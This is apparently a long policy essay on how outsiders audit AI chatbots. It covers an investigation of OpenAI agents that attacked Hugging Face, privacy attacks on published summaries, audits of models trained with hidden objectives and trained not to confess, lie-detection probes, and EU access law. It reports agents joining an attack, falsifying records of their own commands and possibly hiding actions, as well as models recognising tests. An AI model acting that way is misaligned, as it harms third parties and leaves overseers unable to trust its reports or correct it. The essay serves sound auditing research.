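OpenAI gave outsiders much closer access after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their six days on OpenAI's premises. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They read the agents' logs, which consisted of about 1,300 transcripts of actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

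The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, including how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

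They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. This limited what they could learn about causes. Logs can show that an agent joined the attack after reading a certain message, but to find out whether the message caused the agent to join, an investigator would have to run the model again without that message.

OpenAI also supplied the data. It had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and a sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out the data's limitations, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript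 each one came from. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. Other auditors could use this check when a company holds two records of the same events.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model they relied on, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under investigation. It found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified the record of its own commands, but it missed other cases that the investigators knew about. The agents' written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

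The investigators took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the only external investigation of the incident, and contrast a few embedded evaluators who have a lot of access with a larger number of auditors who have less access but more independence. An auditor with an ordinary account has less to lose than an embedded evaluator, who can lose the next invitation by offending the company.

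### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, sexual lives and employers, and they often mention friends and relatives who have never used the service. People who donate their conversations have at least agreed to let researchers read them, but people whose conversations are in a company's logs usually have not. Nicholas adds that users who fear exposure may stop using chatbots for purposes that help them. For example, someone who would have asked a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might not ask anyone.

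Removing names from conversation logs is not enough to protect users' privacy. A message that mentions a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job can identify its writer. Auditors often need these identifying details to judge a response, since medical advice that is safe for one patient may be dangerous for another.

Totals and summaries can leak information too. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Readers can work out that the one remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if the company withholds that category.

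Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, demonstrated a more serious leak. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with public ones, and acted as an attacker who could add conversations to the data. When the attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, the published summaries revealed the person's illness in up to 65% of cases. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

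Anthropic had asked a team at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's results. The team did not identify any users in two weeks with $1,000 in Claude credits. But it worked from the published results and did not plant conversations. Anthropic considers planting impractical because an attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance and most planted conversations would never enter the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details, and that malicious actors already send chatbots huge numbers of messages.

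Random sampling protects individuals because if a study uses one conversation in 1,000, any particular conversation has only a 0.1% chance of being included, no matter how many others the attacker plants. Larger and more frequent studies are more useful to auditors, but they weaken this protection. The attack shows that several imperfect filters in a row can all fail at once, but it does not show that anyone's data leaked from the pilot.

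### Comparing the designs

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a series of filters. The publisher adds random noise to each total, so that the results would look almost the same with or without any one person's data. Formally, let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ only in one person's conversations. For every set of possible results R,

P(result in R, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in R, given D′)

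In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's conversations can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. If each person can add at most one to a count, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14. That hardly matters for a count of 10,000, but it makes a count of 20 unreliable. If one person can add up to 50, the noise is 50 times as large. The guarantee covers only privacy, so a total is still wrong if the classifier behind it was wrong. Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy for Clio because it is difficult to apply to written descriptions.

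A secure room, or "data clean room", restricts where the analysis happens. In the strict version, outsiders can run calculations on the records but can't see them. The ChatGPT study used a clean room to match users with information about their jobs and education, and released results only for groups of at least 100 people, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. In a looser version, much like the one in the copyright case, outsiders can read conversations but can't take copies away.

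| Design | What outsiders see | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run queries | Totals and summaries | Broad patterns of use | They can't check the classifications |
| Secure room with reading | Individual conversations | Checking a company's figures | Strangers read private chats |
| Differential privacy | Totals with added noise | Publishing common behaviors | Noise hides rare behaviors |
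| Embedded evaluators | Records the company agrees to show | Reconstructing an incident | The company sets the terms |

The designs work better together. A company could classify millions of conversations with its own software and publish the totals, while a few outside auditors read a small random sample in a secure room to see how often the software was wrong. This would expose far fewer people than disclosing the 20 million logs in the copyright case. If auditors read a random sample of 400 conversations that OpenAI's software flagged for suicidal intent, they could estimate the share of false alarms to within five percentage points. They would have to draw the sample themselves or watch the company draw it, so that the company could not leave out unfavorable conversations.

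Missed cases are harder to measure. If the auditors read 3,000 messages that the software had not flagged and found no sign of suicidal intent, the rate among unflagged messages could still be as high as 0.1%, which is twice the rate OpenAI reported for all messages. The auditors can get a better estimate by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold for flagging, where most of the missed cases are likely to be. But if someone hints at suicide in words that the software scores as completely harmless, the auditors will probably miss it too.

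## Access to weights and internal activations

The outside investigators at OpenAI could read logs but could not rerun the main model. An auditor who holds a model's weights can always rerun it.

Social media platforms have no close equivalent to a language model's weights. The weights and the software that runs them make up a complete working model, which an auditor can copy, keep unchanged for years and test with any prompt. A recommendation algorithm works on constantly changing data about users and posts, so an auditor who obtained its code still couldn't recreate last year's feeds.

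### What auditors can do with weights

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for giving auditors access to a model's weights and internal activations. They call query access "black-box", full access to weights and activations "white-box", and access to training data, documents and the company's own test results "outside-the-box". They mainly argue that queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every prompt. The 3/n rule can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for prompts from the same mix as the test.

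The most basic use of weights is to rerun a model exactly. The model gives the same answer every time if the prompt and random seed stay the same and the arithmetic doesn't vary with batch size. Two auditors who disagree about an alarming answer can both reproduce it, then change one word of the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

Auditors can also fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further on new examples. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models may still have the dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safeguards. Auditors can therefore use fine-tuning to uncover knowledge that a model would normally refuse to share. This matters most for models that anyone can download and for services that let customers fine-tune. For other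 chatbots, it shows what someone who stole the weights could do, but ordinary users may never receive the answers it uncovers.

Weights also make it easier to search for prompts that cause failures. Software can use them to calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect the probability of a chosen answer. It then swaps in the tokens that look most promising, tests the result and repeats. The resulting prompts are often gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try. Some prompts that researchers built using open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

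An auditor can skip the prompt and alter the activations directly. Casper and colleagues argue that if a model withstands this, auditors can be more confident about its worst behavior. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that would produce those activations.

The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from them. An auditor could use probes to test whether a model panders to users' politics. Casper and colleagues point out that if no probe could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample answers. But auditors will rarely get such a result. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, one phrase about the user's party changed the answers of all six models, so the information must have been in their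 activations. Finding such information with a probe also doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### The hidden-objectives audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

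According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the researchers who created the model first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

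Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues add that access to weights and training data led to success, whereas the team limited to an API failed.

The result favors deeper access, but it comes from only four teams, and weights were not the only advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on the training data. When they gave an AI agent the data that contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. An auditor could run that search without reading activations, but the training data of a model with a real hidden motive might contain no such documents.

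### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried to read the motive from the activations. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the target model. The first turns an activation into a short written explanation. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training reduces the error

average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

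where h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the rebuilt one. An explanation that contains more information about the activation allows a more accurate reconstruction. The finished tools accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI agent with the tool but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools. That is a real advance, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer of the model the researchers examined. Explanations of a layer near the middle mentioned reward models, while those of a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

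The tool may also help detect when models recognize tests. On a standard set of programming problems, the explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 26% of cases. The figure was 16% in a test of whether it would delete important files, although the model never mentioned a test. It was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these figures are useful only for comparing sets of prompts. They counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned a test, so the percentages depend on the number of samples.

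Explanations can be false, because training rewards accurate reconstruction without checking each statement. Some describe details that are absent from the conversation. An auditor can catch those by reading the conversation, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across explanations and seeks other evidence before relying on them. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian, the explanations repeatedly suggested that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

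Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model guessed the native language of an essay's author more accurately from the explanations than from the essay, which suggests that its activations contained information it could not otherwise report. As training continued, the explanations at first revealed more about how the model had solved mathematics problems, but then revealed less, even as the reconstructions improved.

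They also tested whether explanations could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor changes to the tool improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing cite an earlier finding that several tools of this kind were no better than a plain transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behavior. Auditors can answer that question more simply by changing the prompt and running the model again.

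Other tools for reading activations, such as *activation oracles*, have their own weaknesses. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how such a tool can develop blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal. An oracle that reports nothing suspicious may therefore have missed something.

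### Internal tools compared with better prompts

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison of internal tools and queries. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

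With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. With this tool, a second model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of attempts when it had the target write the user's next message, and in 51.6% when it prefilled the target's answer. Both methods also used a second model to write varied prompts.

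Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind of training, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which changed activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

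Internal evidence was most useful when it helped the auditing agent decide what to ask. Some models opposed AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts using chat alone. When it had a tool that listed the concepts active inside the model, it saw several related to AI governance, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight of 16 attempts. Prefilling with varied prompts succeeded in 15 of 16.

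These results weaken the argument that auditors need access to the weights, though the agent may have used the internal tools badly. It often had relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, and a more capable agent might do better. The best query tools also need more access than a chat interface provides. When Rager and colleagues used prefilling to search for refusals, several major companies did not offer it, so an outside auditor may need a company's cooperation even for tests that don't use the weights.

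Nobody knows how well any of these tools find behaviors that arise without deliberate training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviors carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues say implanted behaviors may be easier to find because narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of the model.

### How much access, data and computing power auditors need

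Goyal and colleagues (November 2026) varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power (measured by the size of the probe that carried out the audit). For every combination, they trained probes and tested them on new cases, repeating this 64 times with different random choices. The method requires models for which the researchers already know the correct audit result, so it is useful for planning audits rather than carrying them out.

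| Task | Models audited | Result with outputs only | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detecting falsified responses | 1,500 small classifiers | No better than chance | Access to scores and internal layers |
| Detecting lies | Four open language models | Good, but varied between models | The internal layer nearest the output |

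The first two tasks used classifiers with fewer than 1,000 weights each, which read five numbers and predict one of two categories. In the first, the auditor had to estimate how far apart a model's average predictions were for two groups:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

With larger probes, increasing queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, and more outputs make those averages more precise.

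In the second task, a dishonest developer received one query but returned the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen falsified response a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50, and perfect separation gives 1. Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50 however many queries they used, so an auditor who suspects this kind of fraud can't make up for missing access with more queries. The score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost.

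The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under a system prompt that told it to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes were given the question and reply but not the system prompt.

Without activations, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With one internal layer, probes trained on only 100 transcripts did better, reaching 0.92, and 3,000 transcripts raised this to 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For the Mistral model, however, more transcripts could make up for missing activations.

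Even with an AUROC of 0.98, most flagged replies would be honest if lies were rare. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of lies would also flag about 5% of honest replies.

More seriously, the probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar kinds of lies, such as a model claiming not to know something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made these results slightly worse. The probes may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive in the activations, rather than lying itself. An auditor looking for lies that nobody requested could therefore get a reassuring result from a probe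 that can't detect them.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access can be traded for data and computing power at an "exchange rate". Their experiments support this for estimating fairness and partly for detecting lies, but the specific rates come from three tasks, two of them on models far simpler than a chatbot. The safest lesson for an audit against a specification is that the access an auditor needs depends on the rule. If a rule bans certain content, many graded answers will be the most useful evidence. If it bans lying but tolerates honest mistakes, a false answer could be either, and activations might help auditors tell which if probes become more reliable.

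### What weights leave out

Weights do not contain the system prompt, the filters or a user's saved memory. An auditor with only the weights behind Microsoft's Copilot would not have found the separate layer that was probably blocking election questions. The company would also have to supply the system prompt and the other software. Nor can an auditor tell from a copy of the weights whether users are getting answers from the same model. Confirming that requires the checks on deployed models described earlier.

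Weights also contain no record of how people use a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed real conversations to learn that signs of test awareness were rarer in ordinary use than in tests.

Even strong internal evidence may not show that a model broke its specification, because the specification mostly concerns outputs. If a model gives good medical advice while its activations suggest that it has classified the prompt as a possible test, the advice still complies, but the activations give auditors a reason to test the same rule with more realistic prompts.

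### Security objections and possible arrangements

Companies fear theft most, because someone who copies the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators might misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, leak details of the security systems, or unintentionally carry a company's technical knowledge to a rival that they also evaluate. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. But refusing deeper access does not remove the danger of theft. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary APIs to extract training data and train imitations of a model.

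One solution is to keep the weights on the company's servers and let auditors submit analyses to run there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one version, the auditor develops a test on a mock model and the company runs it on the real one. For the lie-detection task, an interface that returned activations from one layer would have provided most of the benefit.

Such an interface needs careful design because it could reveal the weights. In part of its calculation, a model multiplies a list of activations x by a table of weights W. An auditor who sees both x and Wx for enough different inputs can solve for W. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the analysis on the right model and returned the real results.

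Auditors can instead work on the company's premises, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators temporary accounts and escorts, and limiting each evaluator's access to what they need. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements, as employees already do. Casper and colleagues think employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, because rival companies regularly recruit them. But they acknowledge that without legal backing, a company might have less power to enforce its rules on visitors.

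The remaining option is to accept less access in return for more queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, partly because it carries fewer risks and doesn't depend on how a model works inside. An auditor could therefore run the same test on models from several companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a higher standard, defining frontier AI auditing as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information". That standard makes sense for checking claims about a company's internal practices or looking for falsified results, but it would be excessive for finding out whether a chatbot gives worse answers in Greek.

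Security arrangements do not settle who controls the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people in September 2026, calls for evaluators inside companies to keep full editorial control, disclose what access they had, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. These conditions matter more for internal evidence than for queries, because any customer can repeat a published prompt, but hardly anyone outside a company could rediscover a finding about its model's activations if the company removed it from a report.

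## What EU law lets outsiders and regulators see

When a company invites an evaluator in, the evaluator has to accept the company's terms, but two EU laws can compel a company to open its records. The DSA covers online services, and the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers AI systems and the models behind them.

### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold. That figure is an average for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026). Six months earlier it was 120.4 million.

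OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Fines for a breach can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and can return results in any format. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI did not contest this.

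The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that OpenAI might have liked that because platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload. Applying it to a chatbot would have implied that the model's answers are somebody else's content.

### Whether ordinary chat is covered

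*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites 46% as the share of ChatGPT queries that involve a web search. If the DSA covers only those queries, slightly more than half fall outside it. ChatGPT also triggers searches automatically, so OpenAI's software would determine whether the law applied to each message.

Stan relays an example from Politico in which a request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be, even though misinformation could easily arise there. In February 2026, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and chat were one service or two, MLex reported. The designation did not settle the question because it refers simply to "ChatGPT". Marco Bassini of Tilburg University writes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*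 that the Commission could still apply the rules to the search features or to all of ChatGPT.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways the risk assessment under Article 34 could extend to the chat function. The assessment must also cover the service's "related systems", and they think chat may be one. Even if it isn't, they argue, the assessment has to examine how OpenAI designed the model, because that design affects the search answers. They also mention a precedent against including chat, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but left out its messaging.

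Their second argument is easier to defend. A language model writes ChatGPT's search answers, so any tendency to flatter users or invent facts could affect them too, and OpenAI could hardly assess that risk without studying the model. This argument supports access to information about the model's general tendencies, but it does not clearly entitle anyone to learn how often ChatGPT mishandles suicidal users in chats without search. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission may investigate the functions behind the service and any related system, which gives the regulator room to take the broader view.

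Lorente and Gardhouse, writing before the designation, go further and claim that even chat without web access is a kind of search. They argue that training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's weights, and that users retrieve information by asking questions. They cite research in which models retrieved some facts through simple, interpretable operations, which they regard as equivalent to looking something up in an index. But the DSA defines a search engine's users as people who see information "indexed and presented" on its interface, and Lorente and Gardhouse concede that this is a potential problem for chat without web access. A model that answers from its weights doesn't retrieve anything from a website at the time and usually can't identify which site a fact came from. Joan Barata, a legal scholar quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT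 Under the DSA*, had already warned in October 2025 that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense.

They also argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform, because it stores users' prompts, which makes it a hosting service, and because it publishes "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up and share with others. The claim about custom GPTs is strong, since any registered user can search for and open them. But outsiders don't know how many people use custom GPTs, so they can't tell whether the number reaches the 45 million threshold. The claim about stored prompts helps an auditor less, because an audit of the model examines its responses rather than what users write.

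### Duties that assume a list of results

In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) supports the designation but finds that several duties fit a chatbot badly. Article 38 requires a very large service that recommends content to offer at least one version that does not profile the user. On a platform, that could be a chronological feed. ChatGPT blends the sources it picks into one answer, so it is hard to tell what it ranked or how prominently. OpenAI could let users turn off memory, but the answer would still depend on what they had said earlier in the conversation, which may include their job, health and politics.

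The advertising rules raise a similar problem. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation, and Article 39 will require it to publish a repository of them. The repository must give the main parameters that an advertiser used to target particular groups. OpenAI instead lets advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that hints describe conversations, not groups of people, and she wants the Commission to issue guidelines that close this gap. Including the hints in the repository would also help audits of conduct, because anyone could check whether a company had asked for its ads to appear in conversations where people describe symptoms.

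### What counts as public in a private service

Researchers who want publicly accessible data under Article 40(12) apply directly to the company. A national regulator can't make this request for them, according to *Article 40 DSA* by Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base. The right covers millions of posts on a social network but much less in ChatGPT.

Custom GPTs are the clearest case of publicly accessible data. A researcher could collect their names and public descriptions and look for ones that offer services such as unlicensed therapy. Shared conversations are less certain. Anyone with the link can open one, but ChatGPT has no public directory of them, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that they don't meet the DSA's test for dissemination to the public. But that test is part of the definition of a platform, and Article 40(12) is worded differently.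 A researcher could reasonably argue that a page anyone can open without logging in is publicly accessible, though finding the links would be difficult.

ChatGPT's answers are the most valuable data that Article 40(12) might cover. Anyone can ask ChatGPT a question, just as anyone can search Google, so a researcher could argue that the answers are publicly accessible data and that the article protects collecting them automatically. That would give auditors something close to the safe harbor that Mozilla asked companies to offer voluntarily. OpenAI could reply that an answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, and that the article covers only data the company already displays. If regulators accept the researcher's reading, auditors could use the right to test prompts they choose, but not to learn how often real users send those prompts.

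### What a vetted researcher could request

Article 40(4), which covers vetted researchers' access to non-public data, is the relevant provision for studying real use. Coimisiún na Meán states that "any type of data may be requested" if the application meets the conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists examples from social media and online shopping, most of which have an equivalent in a chatbot.

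| Example in the regulation | Chatbot equivalent | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Users' content exposure and engagement histories | Conversation logs | How often a behavior occurs |
| Data used to personalize recommendations | Saved memory | Whether the model ignored what it knew about a user |
| Results of tests on new features | Comparisons of model versions | Whether an update made violations more common |
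| Moderation systems and their changelogs | Filters and past system prompts | Why the service blocked an answer, and since when |

Companies may resist this broad reading. Neither the DSA nor the regulation defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms have exploited this gap by taking the word to mean predefined sets of aggregated, anonymized numbers. Under that definition, a researcher could get a count of health conversations but not read any of them. The regulation's own examples weigh against this narrow reading because they include histories of what individual users saw. The regulation also requires companies to publish a catalog of their data as a guide for researchers, who may request data that the catalog doesn't list.

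Weights are a harder case. They are stored numbers, so they are data in the ordinary sense, but a company could readily object to sharing them on grounds of security and trade secrets. Most research on systemic risks would not need them.

### A sample request

Suppose a university team wants to know how often ChatGPT gives Europeans dangerous medical advice, and whether a safety update has helped. Its application might read as follows:

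- Purpose: to measure a risk to public health under Article 34 and to assess one of the measures that OpenAI reports taking against it under Article 35.
- Conversations: one randomly chosen conversation about symptoms from each of 3,100 EU accounts in the four weeks before the update, and the same number from the four weeks after it.
- Context for each conversation: the model version, the language, whether ChatGPT searched the web, whether a filter intervened, and any saved memory in the prompt.
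- Background: the system prompts in force, the total number of EU conversations in each period, and the method OpenAI used to identify those about symptoms.
- Access: reading and analysis inside a secure environment for six months, with no copying of conversations.
- Publication: totals, error margins and the grading guide, free of charge.

The regulator would first ask whether the team needs all this. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says applicants must consider whether public data would serve their purpose. The team has a good answer, because donated chats come from people who chose to share them, and test prompts can't measure prevalence. It can also justify the sample size. If 2% of conversations contained dangerous advice before the update and 1% after it, 3,100 conversations from each period would give a 90% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 95% confidence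 level. A request for 20 million, the number in the copyright case, would be much harder to defend.

Privacy is the more serious obstacle. The GDPR gives health information special protection, so the team must name a legal basis for using it and show that it has assessed the risks. EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of EU data protection authorities, adds that a company that has identified systemic risks probably must carry out a formal impact assessment, so OpenAI may have to write one as well. The secure environment limits leaks, but it can't make a detailed medical story anonymous to the people who read it.

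The privacy rules also affect the grading. Vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone outside their application, including a journal's reviewers, so every doctor who grades an answer must be on the application from the start, and replacing one means applying again. The team also could not safely send the conversations to another company's model for grading. It would have to run a model inside the secure environment, which the regulation requires to provide enough computing power for the project. Outsiders could not read a disputed answer and challenge the grade, as they can with a public post.

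OpenAI could then ask for changes. It could probably get temporary chats excluded on the grounds that it no longer has them, since it keeps them for 30 days and the regulator can take about 16 weeks to process an application. The team would have to leave these chats out, even though people may use them for their most sensitive questions.

OpenAI might also object that the system prompts are trade secrets or that disclosing them would help people evade its filters. The European Commission's regulation treats commercial interests as a reason to change how researchers get access, not as an automatic reason to refuse it. The regulator must also consider how likely and serious the alleged harm is, and whether the access conditions already prevent it. If the objection still succeeded, the team could settle for version numbers, which would show when a system prompt changed without revealing its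 contents.

The request would be most open to challenge on its coverage, because OpenAI could argue that conversations without a web search fall outside the designated service. The team can prepare for this by sampling 3,100 conversations with a search and, separately, 3,100 without one in each period. If the regulator excluded the conversations without a search, the others could still support a finding.

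If OpenAI contested a request by asking for changes and then for mediation, the deadlines in the DSA and the regulation would add up to nearly eight months, not counting holidays, extensions or lawsuits. By then, OpenAI might have replaced the model whose answers the team was studying. That delay is acceptable for measuring past harm, but the findings would come too late to warn users.

### How access has worked for platforms

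Platforms have had these duties for longer, and their record is poor. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches was obstructing access to public data, since X's terms forbade even eligible researchers to scrape it. OpenAI's terms have also forbidden users to extract output automatically, and the decision would count against that ban if that output is publicly accessible data. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made public data burdensome to request and often supplied partial or unreliable data. AliExpress avoided a decision by making commitments that the Commission accepted.

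Vetted access opened only in late October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe an application that their team filed on the first day. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that TikTok's research API failed to return, reports from users and internal guidelines for moderators. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions:

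- the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers;
- it had said too little about its independence from commercial interests;
- it had not shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential;
- it had not justified the data and the periods it asked for;
- it had not explained how it would publish results while protecting personal data.

The first failure was on a technicality, because the three members' proof that they worked at Dutch universities was not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the case. They then learned that the Dutch regulator's assessment was a non-binding opinion and that Ireland would decide under Irish law. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for following the standards that win research grants, and they now advise applicants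 to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

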